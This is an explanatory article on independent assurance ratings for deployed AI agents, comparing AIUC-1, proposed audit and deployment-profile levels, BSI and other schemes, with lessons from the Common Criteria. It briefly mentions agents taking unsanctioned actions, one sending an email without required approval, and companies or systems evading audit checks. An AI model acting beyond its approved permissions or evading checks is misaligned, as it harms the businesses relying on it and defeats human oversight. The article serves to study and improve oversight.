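# Assurance levels for deployed AI agents: what an independent rating can and cannot certify

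## What an assurance level is and who is involved

An assurance level is a summary grade, such as "Level 2" or "certified", that an outside assessor gives to a deployed AI agent. Buyers, insurers and regulators use the grade to decide whether to trust an agent they have not examined themselves. Similar assessments are older in other fields, where accountants sign opinions on company accounts and laboratories evaluate security products against the graded levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security. The practice is recent for AI agents, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures them, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Schemes still differ on whether the grade describes the agent, the measures that contain it or the strength of the evidence.

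### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent connects a language model to tools, such as a database or a payment system, and uses them to carry out a task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on agents in banks and similar firms, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their tools, which can change something in the world, sometimes beyond what anyone intended.

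Example (invented):

An online retailer runs a customer-support agent that reads order records, emails customers and issues refunds of up to $200. The agent handles 40,000 tasks a month.

The agent sends refunds itself, whereas a chatbot in the same job could wrongly tell a customer that a refund was due, but an employee could still catch the mistake before any money was sent. If the agent gets one task in a thousand wrong, it makes 40 mistakes a month, and 40 wrong refunds at the limit would cost the retailer $8,000.

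How much a mistake matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely on that basis. Reading an order changes nothing, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and they count executing a payment as irreversible. The refund agent does all of these. Judging by actions alone, they consider an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read. However, access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

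An assessor therefore has to examine the deployment, meaning one agent as it runs in one place. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by the model and its version, the software around the model and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time when this configuration was in force. They give the example of a product that runs in a test environment with read-only access and then runs again with live credentials. The product is the same, but the risks are very different. Likewise, if the retailer raised its refund limit from $200 to $2,000 in a settings file, the model would be identical but each mistake could cost ten times as much.

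Security agencies ask about the same things. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance on agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, organisations need to know which agent is acting, who authorised it, what it can reach and whether a given action is within its scope. They can't learn any of this by testing the model alone.

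The model still matters. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that train the most capable models. They argue that an audit of a business building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model or system. Hsu and colleagues accept model tests as one input to the assessment of a deployment, but never as a substitute for it. The two positions are compatible, but together they are difficult for the retailer's assessor to satisfy. The assessor can inspect the refund limit, the credentials and the logs, but will usually have to rely on the supplier or another assessor's work for evidence about the model.

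### The parties and who pays whom

Seven kinds of party have a stake in a rating, and one organisation can fill several of these roles. The payments below are typical, but schemes vary.

| Party | What it does | Where the money goes | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or the agent product | Sells to the deploying organisation; may pay for an assessment of its own product | Whether a rating will satisfy customers |
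| Deploying organisation | Runs the agent, sets its permissions and answers for it | Pays the developer and, for its own deployment, the assessor | Whether the agent is fit to run, and what to fix |
| Assessor | Examines evidence, tests the agent and signs a conclusion | Earns a fee from the organisation under assessment | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Scheme owner | Writes the standard and decides who may assess against it | Earns fees from applicants or assessors | Whether assessors apply the standard properly |
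| Accreditation body | Checks the assessor | Earns fees from assessors | Whether the assessor is competent and impartial |
| Insurer | Pays for losses that its policy covers | Earns premiums from the developer or the deploying organisation | How often the agent will fail, and at what cost |
| Relying party | Acts on the rating without seeing all the evidence | Usually pays nothing for the rating | Whether the agent is safe enough for its own purpose |

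In the invented case, the retailer pays the assessor, but the parties who most need the answer are the insurer, the company that processes the retailer's payments, and the brands that sell through its site.

The retailer may also have a say in the test. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a joint report on these roles by the American and Canadian accountants' bodies, AICPA and CPA Canada. Either the organisation responsible for the system or the party that commissions the work can select the criteria, and the commissioning party has to judge whether they suit its purposes. The retailer is both, so it can pay for the examination, choose the criteria and receive the rating. The two bodies do require criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable, which rules out the crudest abuse. Brundage and colleagues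 go further and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

An insurer's interest is closer to that of the relying parties, because the insurer loses money when the agent fails. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often make customers take certain steps before certification. The incentive does not extend to losses the policy excludes, because the insurer does not pay for them.

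Some schemes keep the roles separate and others combine them. For ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how a company manages AI, the accreditation body ANAB accredited the audit firm Schellman, which certifies companies. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* uses the definition from the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 17000, in which accreditation is a third party's formal demonstration that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. Under AIUC-1, one company, AIUC, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and accredits the auditors. Schellman (2026) describes its own part in AIUC-1 as collecting audit evidence, reporting and giving guidance on certification. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service, while AIUC watched, and announced full accreditation in November.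 AIUC also sells insurance for agents, so it is the scheme owner, accreditation body and insurer, and does part of the assessor's work.

### The terms

People use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" loosely. Accounting Today reports that the two accountants' bodies found the terms applied to several types of engagement, including some by consultancies or internal teams that may not follow the professional standards that bind accountants. The example of a used car can help show how the terms differ.

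A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects a harmful action by the agent. The $200 limit is one, and so is a log that shows an employee what the agent did. On the car, the brakes and the dashboard warning light are controls.

Assurance is the work of gathering enough evidence to support a conclusion that other people can use. For example, someone who pays a mechanic to inspect a car before buying it is paying for assurance. In accounting, the practitioner must plan the procedures around risk and materiality (roughly, what is large enough to matter to the reader) and then report an opinion.

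An attestation is the assessor's signed conclusion, based on the evidence examined, that a stated claim met stated criteria on a given date or over a given period. A mechanic's signed note that the brakes met the legal standard on 3 May is an attestation. ISO/IEC 17000 uses the word more broadly to include a company's attestation about its own product, which it calls a declaration. A declaration may well be true, but it doesn't give the reader an independent check.

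Certification is a decision by a scheme that a subject meets its standard, usually with a mark, an expiry date and rules for withdrawal. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, formally defines it as a third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. A car's roadworthiness certificate is an example. A public authority sets the test and approves the garages, and the certificate expires after a year.

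A guarantee is a promise about outcomes, with a duty to pay or put things right if the promise fails. For example, a car dealer might agree to replace the gearbox if it breaks within twelve months. According to a note to the ISO definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the assurance in a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. Readers often assume that it does. Auditors call this problem the expectations gap, which Brundage and colleagues define as the distance between what the public believes audits guarantee and the narrower job that auditors actually have.

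Limited and reasonable assurance are two strengths of conclusion in professional auditing. The accountants' institute ICAEW explains them under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively. A mechanic, for example, would need to test a car's brakes before stating that they meet the standard. For limited assurance, the practitioner gathers less evidence and states the conclusion negatively. After only walking round the car and questioning the owner, the mechanic could state that nothing came to light to suggest that the brakes fail the standard. Neither level removes the risk of a wrong conclusion entirely, and ICAEW says that absolute assurance does not exist.

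### Why buyers want one grade

Buyers have too many agents to inspect. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform (cited in Hsu and colleagues). A firm that deals with such a bank cannot examine each agent, and will often struggle even to compare their descriptions, because every institution uses its own vocabulary. So the firm relies on what the bank reports about itself. Buyers that do investigate tend to write a new questionnaire for each supplier. Schellman, which sells a remedy, plausibly names these bespoke risk assessments as a cause of slow procurement.

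Buyers would rarely receive the full audit report, even if they had time to read it. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. They would give the full report to the audited company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would receive a summary or a redacted version. Current practice is similar. One practitioner told the Journal of Accountancy that most people who present results to customers borrow from SOC reports, the standard accountants' reports on a service company's controls, and produce something like SOC 3, the short version for general readers.

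FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that checks what agents are allowed to do before they do it. The security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 of the product. By FIOR's account, which Biometric Update reported in November 2026, it found none unmet and one area of doubt, concerning accessibility. A buyer can take in that summary at a glance, but working through the 72 claims would take much longer, even though they cover a single control with no agent attached to it.

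There is also an economic argument for independent ratings. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careless developer can charge less and win the sale. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to correct this by making the difference visible. The argument depends on the grade being hard to earn, since a grade that both developers can obtain does not help buyers distinguish them.

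Surveys suggest strong demand for assurance, though most of the figures come from firms that sell assessments. The British Standards Institution (BSI) cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Deloitte found that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years and that 21% have a mature model for governing them, according to Help Net Security's *Deloitte strengthens AI governance to support trusted enterprise adoption* (2026).

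However, a single grade does not give many buyers the information they need to make their decision. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, lists what an executive choosing a vendor needs to know: the assessor's identity and expertise, the safeguards the examination covered, and what it left out. "Level 2" includes none of this. If the refund agent's insurer is worried about fraud and the assessor tested only the accuracy of the emails, the grade could be sound but useless to the insurer. It makes sense to treat a grade as a pointer to the report behind it.

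### The market in late 2026

By late 2026, buyers could find several kinds of AI assurance. Individual agents could be certified, chiefly under AIUC-1, and accountants offered reports on controls, which the AICPA agreed in October to pair with AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Companies could have their AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Single AI products could undergo tests and risk assessments, including two that BSI launched on 14 October. The EU's AI Act also requires conformity assessments for some high-risk systems, though the main deadline has moved to December 2027. Researchers had proposed other scales of levels, but in September Hsu and colleagues found no shared framework for describing or testing the reliability of agents in financial services. Providers ranged from accountants to product-testing companies such as DEKRA and TÜV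 SÜD, and Sensiba listed itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the auditors for AIUC-1 alone. Governments were encouraging outside assurance. The UK published the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and in a White House accord of 29 September 2026 large AI developers committed to outside assessment of their safeguards, although Desai objects that the accord leaves open who may carry out the work and what independence requires. These services are not interchangeable, and Biometric Update suggests asking of each one what is being assessed, against which requirements, by whom, and what the certificate will count for.

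## Deciding what the level measures

The scheme owner has to decide what a level measures before an assessor can award "Level 2". A level can measure how well the agent and its controls performed, how strong the evidence for that finding is, or how demanding the requirements were. These can vary independently, so a buyer who mistakes one for another can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate rating.

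### One result, three grades

Example (invented):

The retailer's own staff put 2,000 test requests through its refund agent. The agent handles 1,998 of them correctly, and the payment system blocks every attempt to refund more than $200. All the test customers are honest, so none of them lies about a missing parcel or hides instructions to the agent in an email.

| What the level measures | Rule on an invented three-level scale | The refund agent's grade |
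|---|---|---|
| Performance | Level 3 needs at least 99.5% of requests handled correctly and no payment over the limit | Level 3 |
| Strength of evidence | Level 1 needs documents, Level 2 needs tests by the retailer, Level 3 needs tests by an outside assessor | Level 2 |
| Demands of the requirements | Level 1 covers honest customers, Level 2 adds dishonest ones, Level 3 adds skilled attackers | Level 1 |

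All three grades are accurate, and the retailer would naturally advertise the Level 3. An insurer that took it to mean thorough independent testing would be wrong, because nobody outside the retailer ran a test. The grade also doesn't cover fraud, because all the test customers were honest.

A thoroughly examined agent can still perform badly. If an outside assessor ran the tests and found one refund in twenty wrong, the agent would earn the top grade for evidence and a poor one for performance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor using their levels could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their examples are mostly favourable because they expect companies to fix problems before the results come out. Readers may therefore assume that a high level means good safeguards, although the definition doesn't support that.

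### Levels for auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. The levels grade confidence in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still assumes |
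|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
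| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; its hardware; its premises at short notice | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

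At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but could miss those that take skill to draw out. The auditor also would not know whether staff follow the written policies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

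At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could therefore catch a company that published only its favourable results, though probably not one that had hidden an entire training run. AAL-3 is meant to expose most concealment. AAL-4 should be reliable even when a well-resourced company is determined to cheat. Auditing has no established category of "very high assurance", so Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from the verification of arms control treaties.

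In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

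They chose the company as the subject because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. For example, a developer might control its main product well while its staff use an internal tool with far wider permissions. Or it might protect its public service but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run it without any of the safeguards.

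Much of this does not apply when the subject is a single deployment. The refund agent's assessor doesn't need to account for all the computing power at the model's developer, and the retailer couldn't supply the records anyway. But it still matters what the assessor takes on trust. An assessor working at roughly the depth of AAL-1 would send the agent test requests and accept the retailer's word that the live agent has the same settings. At a depth closer to AAL-2, the assessor would read the live settings and the payment logs, and interview the employees who handle disputed refunds. In either case, the conclusion would cover only this agent, not the retailer's others.

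The audit would also have to cost less to suit most deployments. If the retailer's agent makes one mistake in a thousand tasks, its wrong refunds cost at most $96,000 a year. Even the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit is more than three times that, although organised fraud against the agent could make the losses much larger.

### Levels for one deployment

Hsu and colleagues propose three levels for agents in financial firms. These levels also grade evidence, but each rating covers a single deployment, and the two lower levels don't require an outsider.

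For Level 1, an Asserted Profile, the firm compiles its own documents and settings into a standard description of what the agent may do, where, how independently and under what controls. A named owner signs the description, but nobody runs the agent to check it. The retailer's profile would give the $200 refund limit and cite the policy and the settings file as evidence. If the limit was $200 in the policy but $500 in the file, the profile would have to show the conflict.

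For Level 2, a Validated Profile, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. For example, the retailer could ask for a $250 refund and see whether the payment goes through. It could then claim that no critical control failed under the conditions it tested. For Level 3, a Verified Profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a separate report.

Hsu and colleagues hold everything else constant between Levels 2 and 3, so the higher level adds independence but not necessarily harder tests. If the shared test method has a gap, the independent assessor's results will have the same gap. The assessor also still depends on the firm for some evidence. Suppose the retailer says an employee approves every large refund. To find out whether employees consider each request or just click "approve", the assessor needs the retailer's own approval logs.

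Buyers can't use these levels to compare two firms' agents. Each firm tests with its own data, tools and tasks, so two agents at Level 3 may have faced very different tests. For comparisons, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark flag. An independent assessor runs the agent in a shared reference environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time. The results are comparable, but the agent may behave differently in the environment where it actually works. This is why they didn't make the benchmark a Level 4. An agent's level doesn't determine whether it has a benchmark result or how good that result is.

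All of this is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues have not yet decided who counts as a qualified assessor, and they say the benchmark needs more technical work.

The same level number also means different things in the two proposals. Brundage and colleagues require an outside auditor from the first level, whereas Hsu and colleagues introduce one at the third. "Level 1" could therefore mean several weeks of outside examination or a form the firm filled in itself.

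### What the schemes on the market grade

AIUC-1 has a single certificate and no levels. Schellman, which sells the audits, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first identifies gaps and helps the customer close them, before the tests and the audit. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, a successful applicant receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website or sales material.

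The AIUC-1 certificate shows that an agent met a set of requirements. Two certified agents may have performed very differently above the pass mark, and a buyer would need the report to find out. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, but warns that the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data.

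The three schemes that BSI launched in October 2026 each produce a different kind of result, as Biometric Update describes them:

- **Biometric systems.** BSI reviews high-risk systems, such as those for remote identification, under a procedure from the EU's AI Act. Until the authorities designate BSI for this work, the service only helps companies prepare for the formal assessment.
- **Applications built on language models.** BSI tests qualities such as the correctness of answers, factual consistency and toxicity. The customer receives an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement.
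- **Risk management for a product.** BSI assesses how well the developer identifies and controls the product's risks. Successful customers receive a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust.

The language-model test could show that the refund agent's emails are accurate, but its listed criteria don't cover whether the agent pays the right people. The risk assessment is closer to what the insurer needs, but it mainly covers how the retailer manages risk, and a well-managed agent can still make mistakes. BSI also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, audits operational controls for AIUC-1. A supplier that describes its agent as "assessed by BSI" could therefore mean any of at least five services.

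Other organisations publish scores without waiting for a deploying organisation to ask. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched RiskRubric in 2025 to give AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026), the Alliance's chief technology officer, announced an extension to agents and to the servers that connect them to tools, with a new platform planned for the third quarter of 2026. The update also replaces vendor reputation, which counted for 5% of the score, with a measure of whether the system stays within its scope, which will count for 16%. Catteddu concedes that including vendor reputation mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour.

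The updated RiskRubric will also include a confidence index based on how many separate testing tools contributed to the score. A buyer could then distinguish a B based on three tools from a B based on one. The count is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, because three tools that miss the same weakness are not much better than one.

AIRQ is a security rating from Adversa AI, a company that sells protection for agents. It combines an agent's exposure to attack, the damage it could do and its defences. In its press release *AIRQ* (2026), the company says it assessed 100 popular agents and found that 11% were both capable and well defended, and that 98% were critically vulnerable in their default settings. If both figures are right, at least nine of the agents are rated "well defended" despite being critically vulnerable by default. The findings may be compatible if customers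 can turn on defences that are off by default, but a buyer who saw only the favourable label could easily miss that the default settings are unsafe.

| Scheme | Subject | What the result mainly grades |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 (proposed) | A company that develops frontier AI | Strength of evidence |
| Asserted, validated, verified (proposed) | One deployment | Strength and independence of evidence |
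| AIUC-1 | One deployment, chosen by the vendor | Whether it met a fixed set of requirements |
| BSI language-model assessment | One application | Performance in tests |
| BSI risk management assessment | One product, model or system | How well the developer manages risk |
| RiskRubric | A model and, after the update, an agent or tool server | Performance in tests, with a separate index of confidence |
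| AIRQ | An agent product | Exposure, possible damage and defences |

A published product score also can't reflect settings that only the retailer controls, such as the refund limit.

### What happened with the Common Criteria

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory can evaluate a product against a Protection Profile, a standard set of security requirements for that type of product. The product may also receive an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. As *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains, this level describes the depth and rigour of the evaluation. Buyers of security software have for decades misread it as a measure of how secure the product is.

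Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives a deliberately silly example. A customer needs software that paints the screen black. A developer makes a program that very reliably paints it red and gets it evaluated at EAL4. The rating is sound, but the program doesn't do what the customer needs.

Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was writing about Windows 2000. Microsoft announced in October 2002 that the operating system had received an EAL4 certification, according to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The testing firm SAIC had evaluated Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Microsoft's *Overview* presented this as the highest level of evaluation yet achieved, but acknowledged that certified products may still have vulnerabilities.

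That profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covered casual or accidental attempts to breach security and explicitly excluded determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) put it bluntly: users should not connect the computer to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone they didn't fully trust. The profile described the risk in this environment as "moderate", which Shapiro considered a form of grade inflation.

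Some of this criticism went too far. Shapiro claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, but jim (2002), writing on a cryptography mailing list, quoted the standard's description of EAL4, which includes analysis of part of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft also submitted features beyond the profile, such as file encryption and virtual private networks. Shapiro himself accepted that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Linux systems were no better. Even so, the objection to the assumed environment stands, because a deeper evaluation against the same profile would still have assumed friendly users. Similarly, more tests with honest customers would not show how the refund agent handles fraud.

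Later research suggests that deeper evaluation has some value, though less than buyers might hope. *sec-certs* (2023) compared the levels of certified products with the vulnerabilities later disclosed in them. Products with higher EALs had about as many known vulnerabilities as those with lower EALs (a correlation of −0.02), but the vulnerabilities tended to be less severe (a correlation of −0.28 with average severity). This doesn't prove that deeper evaluation made the difference, since products at different levels also tend to be different kinds of product.

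High levels have not ruled out serious flaws either. ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys, affected products certified at high levels, including the chips in Estonian identity cards. Patel (2026) reports in *SoK* that the evaluators had claimed resistance to highly capable attackers, and that the researchers who found ROCA overcame that resistance with a new technique.

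Patel reports that the American scheme has since retired EALs. Every product in a category must now match the same Protection Profile exactly, so a firewall buyer can assume that all certified firewalls met the same requirements and focus on whether those requirements are the right ones.

### One grade or a two-part label

A scheme for agents could publish one grade, or it could report separately what the assessor found and how sure the assessor is.

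The best argument for a single grade is that people will use it. A company with hundreds of suppliers can write "certified agents only" into its purchasing rules, and a junior employee can apply the rule without reading a report. People also tend to drop part of a longer label. Shapiro noted that the accurate way to write the Windows rating was "CAPP/EAL4", with the requirements first and the depth of the evaluation second. The trade press reported only an EAL4 certification.

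The case against a single grade is that it has to combine things that different readers value differently.

Example (invented):

Agent A handles 99.9% of refunds correctly, according to its owner's tests. Agent B handles 99.5% correctly, according to an independent assessor.

A single scale has to rank Agent A above Agent B, below it, or equal to it. The owner of Agent A, who knows that the tests were conducted honestly, would reasonably prefer A. An insurer that can't know this might prefer B. Whatever ranking the scheme owner chooses will be wrong for some readers, and they won't be able to tell from the grade.

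Patel, who has worked as an evaluator, describes a related problem in the Common Criteria. Evaluators finish knowing in detail which functions they tested thoroughly and which they barely reached. The certificate reduces this to the word "certified", so buyers assume testing was equally thorough throughout, when it was most thorough where testing was easiest. Patel's direct experience comes from one laboratory, but any summary grade could have this problem.

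A single grade works well if the scheme fixes both the requirements and the strength of the evidence. Then only the result can vary, and a pass means roughly the same thing each time. This is close to what the American scheme does now. Agent schemes differ on both, and AIUC-1 leaves vendors considerable freedom over what they submit. For now, a two-part label is the better choice. The refund agent's label might read:

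*Found: met the refund standard for honest customers. Evidence: tested by the retailer, with no independent check.*

The first part has to name the requirements, because "met the standard" is meaningless without them. The scheme owner can discourage selective quotation by requiring anyone who uses its mark to show both parts together.

### Matching the level to the stakes

Stronger evidence costs more, so a scheme shouldn't require it for every agent. Brundage and colleagues would weigh the cost of the audit against the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and use higher levels where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. Hsu and colleagues suggest Levels 1 and 2 for lower-risk agents and for building an inventory of everything a firm runs, and Level 3 for agents that could do more harm.

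The retailer's scheme could use these levels as follows.

Example (invented):

| What the agent may do | Most that wrong refunds could cost in a month, at one mistake in 1,000 tasks | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for an employee to approve | Little, if the employee checks each one | Asserted |
| Issue refunds of up to $200 | $8,000 | Validated |
| Issue refunds of up to $2,000 | $80,000 | Verified |

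The scheme owner should start with the amounts, then consider whether anyone can reverse the mistake and who pays for it. A retailer that chooses its own level will tend to overlook the losses of the brands that sell through its site. Hsu and colleagues would allow either the deploying firm or an outside body, such as a regulator, to set the level. The outside body is the safer choice when other people bear much of the loss. An insurer can also set its own minimum, and might reasonably insist on a Verified Profile for the $200 agent.

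Firms with thousands of agents can save money by using the same evidence for many of them. A bank such as BNY, whose agents share an internal platform, can use that platform to limit what any of them can do. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor verify the platform once. Most of the agents could then stay at Level 1, and the bank would pay for further testing only where the risk justified it. But a fault in the platform would undermine the ratings of all the agents at once.

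Whatever level of evidence the scheme requires, it also needs a minimum standard of performance. Otherwise, an agent that gets one refund in twenty wrong could qualify for the $2,000 limit once an independent assessor had verified its error rate.

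## Writing the scope statement

A scope statement specifies which deployment, actions, conditions, criteria and period the assessor's conclusion covers. The retailer and its assessor should agree on it before anyone looks at the evidence, because if they write it afterwards, they can exclude whatever went wrong.

### Why nobody can audit "our agent is safe"

An assessor cannot check the claim "Our agent is safe" because it doesn't define "safe" or specify a period. If the refund agent paid one customer by mistake in October, the retailer could still call it safe while the insurer called it unsafe, and no record would settle the disagreement.

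Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a check that auditors already make before they accept a job, when they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. On this approach, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies:

- the policy the agent must follow, and which version
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the assessor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
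- the decision rule, meaning which findings would support or contradict the claim

In Zhao's example, a firm's document agent emails files to outsiders, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. An auditor would compare the agent's own log with the authorisation server's approval records and the mail gateway's delivery records.

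One email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every email in scope and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor states which record is missing. In the example, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorisation server held no approval, so this email contradicts the claim for the whole of March.

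The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch at once. The firm should therefore stop using the original sentence in its sales material, even if the narrower claim turns out to be true.

Zhao's rule suits claims about every action, but the refund agent also needs a rule that tolerates some mistakes. If the agent makes 40 mistakes a month, "every refund was correct" will always be false. The retailer could set an acceptable rate of incorrect refunds but allow no exceptions to the $200 limit, which the payment system enforces.

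### Identifying the deployment

An assessor needs enough detail to tell whether the agent running today is the one the certificate covers. The following entries show how the refund agent's scope statement could fill in the items Hsu and colleagues use to identify a deployment.

Example (invented):

| Item | Entry for the refund agent | What could happen if the statement left it out |
|---|---|---|
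| Model and version | Model M, version 4.1, hosted by its developer | The retailer could switch to a cheaper model |
| Surrounding software and instructions | Support software 7.3, with the instructions of 28 September | A new instruction could tell the agent to stop asking for proof |
| Tools | Order lookup, email, refunds | Someone could add a tool that issues vouchers |
| Credentials | An account that can read orders and refund the original card | The account could gain access to other customers' cards |
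| Environment | The live US website | The assessor could test a copy with different settings |
| Accountable owner | Head of customer support | Nobody would have to answer for a mistake |
| Date | 1 October 2026 | The retailer could present last year's settings as current |

The list of tools should include those the agent uses through other companies' servers. Hsu and colleagues count these servers' catalogues as part of the deployment, because a new entry can give the agent a new ability even if the retailer changes nothing.

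AIUC recommended a longer list in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list adds the agent's memory, the sources it retrieves information from, the points at which a person must approve an action, and any limits on money, time or volume. Memory is easy to overlook, but an agent that remembers past conversations may behave differently in December than in October even if its software hasn't changed.

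### Why a vendor's certificate does not transfer

Many companies will buy an agent that already has a certificate and hope that it covers them.

Example (invented):

The retailer buys its refund agent from a certified vendor. The vendor's assessor tested the product with a $50 limit and an employee approving each refund. The retailer raises the limit to $200 and turns off the approvals.

The certificate is still accurate about the product the assessor tested. But the retailer's insurer can learn nothing from it about the two decisions that matter most, and the vendor's assessor could not have known about either.

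Hsu and colleagues don't treat a vendor's certification as enough to establish even how autonomous a deployment is, because autonomy depends on the customer's settings. AIUC similarly told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates can inform a buyer's checks but don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in further assessments, but its argument is sound.

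A vendor's certificate can still save the retailer some work. If the vendor's assessor tested whether the product resists hidden instructions in emails, and the retailer runs the same version with the same safeguards, the retailer's own assessor can take those results into account. The retailer should also ask the vendor which controls customers have to set up themselves. AIUC-1 makes evidence on this division of responsibilities optional, so a certified vendor may not have prepared any.

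### A formal scope

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does by itself. O is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent is meant to work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the control envelope, the set of controls around the agent. The approach comes partly from automated driving, where the safe level of automation depends on driving conditions.

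The tiers run from T0 to T4. Each is defined by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it can't continue | A refund agent at this tier (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | A person is already doing the task | Suggests whether a refund is due |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, when a person asks | The person carries on | Drafts one email for an employee to send |
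| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person carries on | Prepares a refund and shows an employee the order and the amount |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person takes over after a handover | Pays refunds of up to $200 and passes unclear claims to an employee |
| T4 | Acts within its limits without approval at the time, while software blocks everything else | The system moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Pays refunds of up to $200 and stops all payments if the records don't match |

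A deployment with no specified limits or fallback gets the status U, for unprofiled, and its owner can't make any claim about its reliability.

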